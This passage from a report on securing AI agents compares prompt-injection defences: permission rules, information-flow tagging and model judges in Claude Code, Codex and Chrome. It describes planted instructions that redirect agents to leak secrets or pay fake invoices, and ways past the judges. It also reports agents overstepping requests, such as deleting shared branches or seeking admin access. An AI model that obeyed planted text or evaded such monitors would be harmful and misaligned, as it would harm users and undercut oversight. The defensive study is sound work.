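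According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site. It tells the user what it would share, with whom and why. A website's instructions can't count as the user's consent. This confirmation helps only if ChatGPT recognises that the information is sensitive.

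### Claude in Chrome and Magentic-UI

Anthropic's browser agent is an extension that runs in the user's own Chrome browser, usually with access to the user's accounts. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, users of the newer side panel approve each action or allow all actions on a site. The older panel shows a plan listing the sites Claude intends to use, and Claude must ask before using any others. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, a model judge reviews each action. The third mode skips both approvals and automatic checks.

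The guide also prohibits Claude, in every mode, from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files and messages. These rules are stricter than those for Google's and OpenAI's agents, and the user would have to pay for the groceries personally. The guide doesn't explain whether code or Claude's own judgment enforces the bans. One ban, on carrying out instructions from emails or web content, requires a model to recognise where an instruction came from.

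Anthropic's rules on entering sensitive information are inconsistent. The permissions guide lets Claude enter it with the user's approval, while Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering it both as an action that needs confirmation and as one Claude may not take. Roesner and Kohlbrenner described banking sites as blocked entirely in early 2026, but Claude now asks for permission to open financial sites. Anthropic still blocks adult and piracy sites, and admits it has probably missed some. Organisations can restrict Claude to their own list of approved sites.

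Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype released in 2025, lets the user set an allow-list of sites for its agent. The agent must ask before visiting any other site, and it also asks before taking actions that would be hard to undo. Its browser runs in a container, separate from the user's own browser and accounts.

For the grocery order, the user could list the recipe site and the grocer at the start. This works well when the user knows which sites the task needs. But if the user wanted the agent to find the cheapest grocer, the agent would have to ask about every shop that wasn't on the list.

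## Permission rules made for a single task

A fixed allow-list broad enough for every task would permit too much, so several research systems generate new rules for each task. Software uses the user's request to determine which tools the agent needs, and with which arguments and recipients, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Ordinary code then enforces the rules on every tool call.

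In the failing-build example, the request justifies running the build and editing the project's files, but not sending a file to an outside address. The code would therefore block that call even if the web page had led the agent to make it. As with a model judge, a model usually has to interpret the request, but it starts from text the user wrote and produces a rule that code can apply the same way every time.

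### Rules for individual tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to the account "alice". Each rule also has a fallback that, when a call is blocked, can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so that the agent tries something else. The code applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither.

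A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of available tools. Companies, developers and users can add permanent rules by hand, and the model's rules can't override them.

The first rules are sometimes too narrow. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, which requires more tools. A model proposes new rules, but it has already read text that an attacker could have written.

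When the model proposes new rules during a task, Progent compares them with the old ones using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no tool call that the old rules didn't. Any expansion needs approval. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict messages to that name without asking. If an instruction planted in an email tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, the solver detects the expansion and the rule needs approval.

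Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

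In both tests the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good rules. Without any updates, the first rules cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. This criticism seems to apply to a version of Progent without the solver. With the solver, the rules can't be loosened without approval, but this offers no protection if the approver accepts every change.

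### Separating the plan from the data

Under Progent, the agent still reads untrusted text and can be misled by it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that plans the task.

It builds on a pattern that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools, and its answers go into named variables. The privileged model can pass a variable to a tool without receiving its contents. Chrome's model judge uses a related separation and never receives page content.

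In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. In one example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. Text planted in the notes can't add a new tool call, because the privileged model never reads it. But it can lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, so the agent sends the attacker the document.

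CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes. It tags them with their source and the people who may read them.
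3. The quarantined model extracts the address and the name. The interpreter records that both came from the notes, so they are no more trustworthy than the notes are.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
5. Before the email goes out, code checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the document. Otherwise it can ask the user.

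An attacker's address would fail the last check, although the user could still approve it by mistake. The planted text could also name the wrong document, which Bob would then receive unless the policy limits its readers to a list that excludes him.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example using private notes and a reply to an email. A planted instruction gets the quarantined model to quote the notes in the reply, and without tags the agent sends it. If the data is tagged, the reply counts as private because one of its sources was private, so code can block the reply.

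The DeepMind paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support the security claim but show that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks. It also took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 4.3 for Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes.

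CaMeL did even worse in tests by AgentDyn's developers. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), it completed no tasks with any model they tried, and no attacks succeeded. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security, since an agent that can't finish any task is also of little use to an attacker. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because each set of tools would have needed extensive policies. Missing policies may therefore explain some of the failure, but somebody has to write them in a real deployment too.

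CaMeL's protection also depends on the interpreter tracking every way data can influence an action. Garby and colleagues identify two gaps in this tracking. The interpreter can miss information revealed by a branch that doesn't run, and an untracked retry loop can leak a little more information on each attempt.

An alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks data everywhere in a program. Its security properties have been proved in the proof-checking language Lean. On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

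### Labels for secrecy and trust

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks data, but it lets the planning model read untrusted text when necessary. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trusted. A result made from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

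Code uses the labels to enforce two main rules. An action with serious consequences must not depend on untrusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can apply either rule or both to a tool, and can require trusted data for only some of its arguments. For example, a developer might require a trusted recipient for a messaging tool but allow untrusted text in the message.

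FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does. The planning model can open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the code may block its next action. In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, because nothing blocked the model's actions after it opened a variable.

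### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to all these systems is that an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do. An agent asked to "complete the tasks due today" knows almost nothing at first about which tools it will need. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the sequence of tool calls depends on the data the agent reads. The table compares the share of tasks in each group with the share GPT-4o completed when it was not under attack.

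| Kind of task | Steps depend on the data | Completed by an ordinary agent without rules | Completed by FIDES with rules |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Banking and Slack had the most tasks of this type and the largest losses. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent. The travel result came from a different problem, GPT-4o's frequent misuse of the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

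AgentDojo may understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks struggled with its more open-ended tasks. *AutoDojo* classes only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the request.

An agent can often plan its steps without knowing what the data contains. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planning model only has to pass the emails to a quarantined model and the summary to the messaging tool. When a task involves a decision, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. The agent might ask whether an email requests a meeting and, if so, extract the details and add the meeting to the calendar. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

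If the planning model has to read the full text, a person can decide whether to trust that text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added this option to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. If an email contains ten jobs, the user would have to approve each resulting action under FIDES. In Prudentia, the user can approve the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking. Prudentia also gives the planning model the rules, so it can look for a plan that complies with them.

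Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they expected protected agents to work without human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that would need a person to approve consequential actions. They measured the share of tasks an agent could finish without an approval prompt. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, this share was 24.3% for an ordinary agent, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% vs. 75.7%).

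The comparison is fairer for products that already ask before each important action. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop every harmful action, and approval fatigue makes this doubtful. Approving a whole email also gives the user only one chance to notice a planted job among the ten. People might read each prompt more carefully if there were fewer, but the tests simulated the approvals, so they can't show whether this happens.

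### Limits learned from past runs

Another way to avoid planning every task is to learn what an agent normally does. Agent-Sentry, from Sequeira and colleagues, records the agent's execution provenance, meaning the sequence of tool calls and the source of each argument.

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells it to email Lily, one of the user's real contacts. An allow-list of approved addresses would let the email through. Agent-Sentry looks at where the agent got Lily's address and makes up to three checks. It first compares the pattern of the agent's calls and data sources with patterns from earlier legitimate and attacked runs. If the result is unclear, it checks arguments such as recipients and account numbers against values from legitimate runs. A model judge decides the remaining cases, which are about 3% of decisions in the main version.

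Sequeira and colleagues tested a version trained by machine learning and another that combines simple hand-written checks. Most tests used runs that the system hadn't learned from:

| Version and test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Machine-learned, on the team's own larger benchmark | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Rule-based, on the same benchmark | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Machine-learned, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 91.2% | 69.1% |
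| Rule-based, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Rule-based, tested on the same AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs it learned from | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last row, overstate how well the approach would work on new tasks. When the machine-learned version was trained only on the team's own benchmark, it allowed just 64.4% of legitimate AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs. Unfamiliar tasks are a problem here too, because a new but harmless sequence of steps can look like an attack.

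On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, Progent allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs. But they gave it one set of rules per agent instead of new rules for each task, so this mostly tested a fixed allow-list. Rules written for the single task of deleting a calendar event, for example, would not need to allow an email to Lily.

Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. A hijacked agent could report this wrongly, and the system's check, which searches the original text, catches only some false reports. CaMeL avoids this weakness because its interpreter sets the tags that record where each value came from.

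In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) tried to learn which tools each type of task needs. Their system, AgentWarden, works with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that gives every session at least 15 tools. AgentWarden sorts the user's first message into one of six task types and hides the tools that type doesn't need. This left four tools for summaries. A second component blocks dangerous calls.

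This barely helped on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to the planted text arriving in tool results, while AgentWarden controls tool calls. That can't be the whole explanation, because Progent also controls only tool calls. Six broad task types are probably too coarse, and hiding some tools doesn't limit which recipients the agent can choose when it uses the others. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a filter that chose tools for each request cut successful attacks from 152 to 20.

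The learning also failed in production testing. Training rewarded AgentWarden for limiting the unused tools it exposed, and both trained versions offered only memory search, whatever the task. The software now detects this and falls back on hand-written rules.

### False information in permitted data

A rule can control where data goes without checking whether the data is true. An attacker could put a false price, date or account number in a file the agent is supposed to read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that emails the user's calendar to John. If the agent follows a fixed plan, text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

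Payments are harder because when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from that file. Strict FIDES rules would block the payment, which is one reason FIDES fails so many banking tasks. Looser rules would let the agent pay a convincing fake invoice. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their model judge can't reliably catch such an invoice either.

Some attacks succeed without any forbidden action. An agent comparing products might choose the attacker's because of a planted review, and the rules would allow the purchase. A planted instruction could also put a phishing link in the agent's answer to the user. Progent and Agent-Sentry aren't designed to stop attacks that affect only the text of an answer.

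The guarantees also assume that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the planning model are trustworthy. If the model misunderstands "cancel my job" and picks the wrong job, the rules may still allow it to be deleted. Kolluri and colleagues say their method can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on mistakes like this. Labels can also be wrong. For example, FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but somebody may have shared it more widely. FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from learning something from the order of the agent's tool calls.

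Coding agents are a harder case than most of those tested. A rule can check the recipient field in an email tool, but a shell command has no such field, so rules for shell commands have the same weakness as the fixed command rules in Claude Code and Codex. Sidik and Rokach also found that one agent framework could run shell commands without going through AgentWarden. They recommend turning off that framework's local shell and adding a sandbox.

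## How a model judge decides

Fixed rules cover shell commands poorly, so some products send these commands to a model judge, which compares the whole command with the user's request. The judge receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls, the proposed action and a written policy. It decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user, and the harness waits for that decision before running anything.

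In the failing-build example, the judge should block the request to send the secrets file, because the policy forbids sending secrets outside and nothing the user wrote calls for it. The judge can make this decision without evidence that a web page prompted the agent's request.

Products differ in which actions they send to the judge and in how much of the session they show it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge reviews most shell commands but reads little of the session. Codex's judge reads more of the session but reviews far fewer actions. Chrome's judge receives only a description of each action.

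### Which actions reach Claude Code's judge

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and to all users in July. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most other Claude apps on those plans. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for scripted runs that don't specify a mode.

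Many tool calls never reach the judge. Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, which settle most of the calls they match.
2. It permits actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder. Protected paths, such as Git's data and the agent's settings, are an exception and go to the judge.
3. It sends almost everything else to the judge, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

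Edits inside the project skip the judge because users can inspect and reverse them through version control, and reviewing them would slow down routine coding. If an allow rule also covers the project's test command, the agent can edit a test and run it without either step reaching the judge. One setting prevents this by suspending all allow rules for shell commands, which makes each command wait for a decision.

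The agent can also read files outside the project without review, although Claude Code asks the user about the first such read. Because the judge usually can't stop the agent from reading a secret, it has to stop the agent from sending the secret out.

A few deletions go to the user instead of the judge. For example, if a command would delete the user's home folder, the terminal shows an approval prompt with a two-minute countdown. Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers in time.

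### A fast answer, then a reasoned one

The judge is usually Claude Sonnet 5, even when a different model runs the agent. In the design Anthropic published in March, it works in two stages. The fast stage is instructed to block when in doubt, and it produces a single token that means block or allow, with no reasoning. If the answer is allow, the action runs.

If the answer is "block", the model gets the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The service can reuse the fast stage's computation for the unchanged part of the input. The model does this extra reasoning only for flagged actions.

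The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage blocks. It can't catch a dangerous action that the fast stage allows, which is why Anthropic made the fast stage so cautious. In Anthropic's tests, the reasoning stage cut the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions that the fast stage had blocked.

In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review an action as part of the same request that runs the agent. If the server returns no decision, Claude Code refuses the action.

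### The written policy

The judge's instructions combine a fixed text with three lists that users and organisations can change. Under the fixed text, the judge has to assess what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to assess the script's contents. The judge also treats a chain of commands as one action.

One of the lists contains the block rules, which fall into four groups:

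| Group | Examples |
| :- | :- |
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting a repository's history, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, installing a new login key, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Trusting something without a reason | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable access keys |
| Skipping review or affecting other people | Deploying to production, changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create |

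The March version had more than twenty rules, and the current documentation lists more than forty. Newer rules cover disabling a test that guards a security feature, and force-deleting a folder identified only by a variable whose value the judge can't find. Anthropic has also relaxed the policy in places. The March version blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch, but the current one allows them by default, unless another rule prohibits what the push contains.

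Another list describes the trusted environment, and the judge treats everything outside it as external. By default, the trusted environment is the working folder and the remote repositories the project was using when the session began. A remote repository that the agent adds during the session is external. A company can add its own domains, storage and services by describing them in ordinary sentences, which become part of the judge's instructions. Trusting a service lets the agent send data to it, but not delete things or use credentials there.

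The remaining list holds exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Anthropic's configuration guide sets out how the lists interact:

- **Hard denials** block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration.
- **Soft denials** block an action unless an exception or the user's explicit request covers it.
- **Exceptions** override soft denials.
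- **Explicit requests** override any soft denial that remains, if the user has specifically described the action the agent is about to take.

A user who wants to do something that a hard denial forbids has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. "Hard" refers only to the rule's priority, and a model still has to recognise that the action matches the rule. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces before the judge runs.

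A developer can add an exception that overrides a soft denial written by their organisation, because Claude Code combines the developer's entries with the organisation's.

### "Clean up old branches"

Much of the policy depends on whether the user authorised an action. An incident from Anthropic's internal log shows how the judge is supposed to decide this. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches can exist on the programmer's computer, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

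The judge first considers the effect of the action, an irreversible deletion on a server that other people may use. This matches a block rule, and no exception applies because the agent didn't create the branches itself. The judge then considers the user's request, which calls for some kind of clean-up but doesn't mention the server or say which branches are old. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent chose where to delete and which branches to delete, and Anthropic's policy treats such choices as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The judge should therefore block the deletion.

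Suppose the user had instead written "delete the branches login-test and old-menu from the server". The command could be the same and just as irreversible, but the user would have named both the action and its targets, so the judge should allow it.

Anthropic's documentation gives similar examples with a force-push, a Git command that can overwrite the shared history of a branch:

| What the user wrote | What the agent proposes | What the judge should do |
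| :- | :- | :- |
| "Clean up the repo" | A force-push | Block, because the request is general |
| "You can force-push" | A force-push to some branch | Block, because the user hasn't named the branch |
| "Force-push this branch" | A force-push to that branch | Allow |
| "Don't push" | An ordinary push, which the policy normally allows | Block, because the user has forbidden it |

An approval normally covers one action, so a similar command later in the session needs a new approval. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it.

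An agent can also exceed a fairly specific request. Someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. The judge blocked this because the role granted far more power than the user had asked for. A check only for relevance to the task might have allowed it.

The judge has to find the user's approvals and prohibitions in the conversation each time, because Claude Code doesn't store them as rules. A prohibition stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent concludes that the condition attached to it has been met. But the prohibition can disappear when the harness shortens a long session, as happened in some of the incidents Zhong and colleagues collected.

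This judge's mistakes tend to be about consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered.

### After a block

When the judge blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent so in the result of its tool call, usually with the name of the rule, and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the decision. The agent then carries on, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the task. The user also gets a notification and can allow the agent to try the blocked action again.

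If the judge blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either limit.

In March, Anthropic described these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. At the time, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached a limit, because there was nobody to ask. The current version refuses the action and lets the run continue, so a hijacked agent can keep proposing new versions of a harmful action, and the judge has to catch every one.

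### Scanning what the agent reads

The judge acts only when the agent proposes an action. A separate program, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If a web page looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning to the agent's prompt that the content may be hostile and that the agent should keep to the user's request. The probe doesn't remove the page, so the agent can still follow any planted instructions.

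In the failing-build example, the attacker would have to write an instruction that redirects the agent despite the probe, and the resulting action would have to look acceptable to a judge that had never read the page. Anthropic argues that the two layers together are much harder to defeat than either alone. This is probably true of an instruction to send secrets to a stranger. It is less clear for Willison's case of a malicious package, where one disguise could get past both layers.

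Chrome also scans every page its agent reads. According to Parker, the scanner runs while the planner works and stops actions based on content it has flagged. Parker accepts that the scanner can't flag everything that might influence the model.

### Work handed to sub-agents

An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of a task. This could mislead the judge, because the main agent's instructions to the sub-agent appear where a user's message would normally be. If the main agent decided by itself to delete the old branches and told a sub-agent to do it, the instruction would look like an explicit request from the user to a judge that checked only the sub-agent's session.

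Claude Code therefore runs the judge at three points. Before the sub-agent starts, the judge checks the assigned task against the user's real messages, which are still available at that point. While the sub-agent works, the judge reviews its actions under the same rules as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the judge examines its work and final report, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it.

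If the judge objects when a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code still delivers the sub-agent's report to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. By then the sub-agent has already acted, so this check mainly protects the main agent from a misleading report. The judge also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

### Why the judge reads so little

Before the judge reads a session, Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, including its descriptions of its commands, and everything the tools returned. An agent trying to finish a task may write that the user has already approved a step, or that a file definitely belongs to it, and the judge may treat these claims as true. Claude Code removes the tool output because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. The judge still gets the user's messages and the commands themselves.

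Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs on its test set of real overeager actions. The judge performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own account to influence the decision. With only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose user messages plus tool calls as a compromise. It gave no figures for this comparison, and the version of the test set it described had only 52 actions, so small differences may not mean much.

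Leaving tool results out of the judge's input removes evidence that the judge may need. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent found the job in a list or invented its name. If the agent runs a script that was already in the project, the input usually doesn't include the script's contents. Even if the agent checks whether a repository is public, the input shows only that it ran the check, not the result.

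Anthropic has since restored some of this information through ordinary code. Claude Code looks up where a push would go. It also runs its own Git check for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and gives the judge the result. Companies can add their own facts through a hook. These additions are safer than raw tool results if trusted code selects them, but a hook that copies text from a web page would let an attacker send text to the judge.

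The judge also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that usually belongs to the project, so a line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the judge. But this weakens the judge's separation from untrusted text, because a downloaded repository can include a CLAUDE.md file. Claude Code does ignore judge settings stored in a project, because a downloaded repository could otherwise include settings that grant exceptions.

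This judge never reads the agent's reasoning, so an agent can't get a dangerous command approved by hiding its motives. But a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps may pass, even if the agent states the plan openly in its reasoning. Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a complement to the judge for such cases.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies on its sandbox for most actions, and OpenAI's Auto-review examines only those that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include running a command outside the sandbox, making a network connection the sandbox blocked, changing a file outside the permitted folders and opening a new website. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

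OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because training the main agent to complete tasks creates pressure for it to treat the sandbox as another obstacle. The reviewer is another Codex agent whose only job is to decide on the request. At launch it used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising both danger and the user's intentions.

This reviewer reads much more than Anthropic's judge does. It receives a shortened record of the session with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. If a user said "cancel my job", the reviewer could read the list of jobs to check who owned the one the agent had picked. Because it reads tool results and the agent's updates, it is exposed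 to any instructions planted in those results and to the agent's explanation of why the request is reasonable.

Auto-review can't stop harm that stays inside the sandbox. If the agent deletes the project's source files with an ordinary command, Codex allows it because the project folder is writable. Claude Code would send that command to its judge, unless a rule had already decided it. But if Codex's reviewer misses a danger inside the sandbox, the sandbox still limits access to files and the network, while a default Claude Code session has no such limits if its judge misses one.

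After a denial, OpenAI tells the agent to choose a substantially safer method or stop and ask. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer reviews the retry too and can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

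Chrome's critic receives the least information of these judges. After the planner chooses a step, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata describing the proposed action, so a planted review on the grocer's site can mislead the planner but can't reach the critic directly. If the critic vetoes a step, it gives the planner feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

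In the grocery example, the critic should veto a step that opens the user's order history, because buying ingredients doesn't require it. A wrong brand of flour would be harder to detect, because adding flour to the cart serves the goal and the critic can't read the page, including the planted review that steered the choice. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is also simpler.

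| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Actions that would need a person's approval, mainly requests to leave the sandbox | Each step the planner proposes |
| Reads | User's messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's updates, tool calls and their results | User's goal and a description of the step |
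| Doesn't read | Agent's prose, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning | Web pages |
| After repeated blocks | Shows approval prompts, or continues if unattended | Ends the turn | Can return control to the user |

### Judging a command by its observed effects

All three judges decide before the action happens, which is a particular problem for shell commands. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles the program. The command follows instructions in a project file, so it deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and the project's history in another. A judge that reads only the request and the command gets identical input in both cases.

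The system that Wu and colleagues built, called Caper, runs the command first and judges it afterwards:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container the agent works in.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records the command's system calls, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of files changed, connections attempted, output produced and credentials read. For small text files, the report shows what changed. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.
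4. A model judge reads the user's task, the session so far, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the judge allows it, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the judge blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do a legitimate job causes harm, such as leaking a credential. The team built the other, YoloFS-Ext, from projects that Zhong and colleagues had created. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

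| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the team's own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

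The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they share a harness, an agent model and a judge model. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Because neither is an Anthropic model, the auto mode row tests Anthropic's design, not the product its customers use. Wu and colleagues left out Codex's Auto-review because most of the harm in these tasks happens inside the workspace, where it wouldn't have reviewed anything.

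A stricter judge could also have prevented much of the harm, but it would have blocked many safe tools too. When Caper's judge read the whole session without the report, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 17.6%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues then had a model predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to. Harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with Caper itself, but the judge still blocked the same share of safe twins. The judge could block bad tools using predicted effects, but it needed the observed effects to approve good ones.

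The version that read only the command and the report did best, with 1.0% harm and no safe twins blocked. This fits Anthropic's finding that extra text can make a judge worse. But the user's wishes are unusually easy to guess in YoloFS-Ext, since hardly anybody who asks to deploy a program wants its source code erased. A judge that hadn't seen the request couldn't tell an authorised deletion of old branches from an unauthorised one.

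The report doesn't make up for a weak judge either. With a less capable model as the judge, the report cut the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Who acts on the evidence also matters. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper takes the decision to keep or undo changes away from the agent that proposed the command.

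Caper adds little delay. Its judge took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to each allowed command. Unfinished work was a larger drawback. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approval, because it declined or paused to ask more often with Caper.

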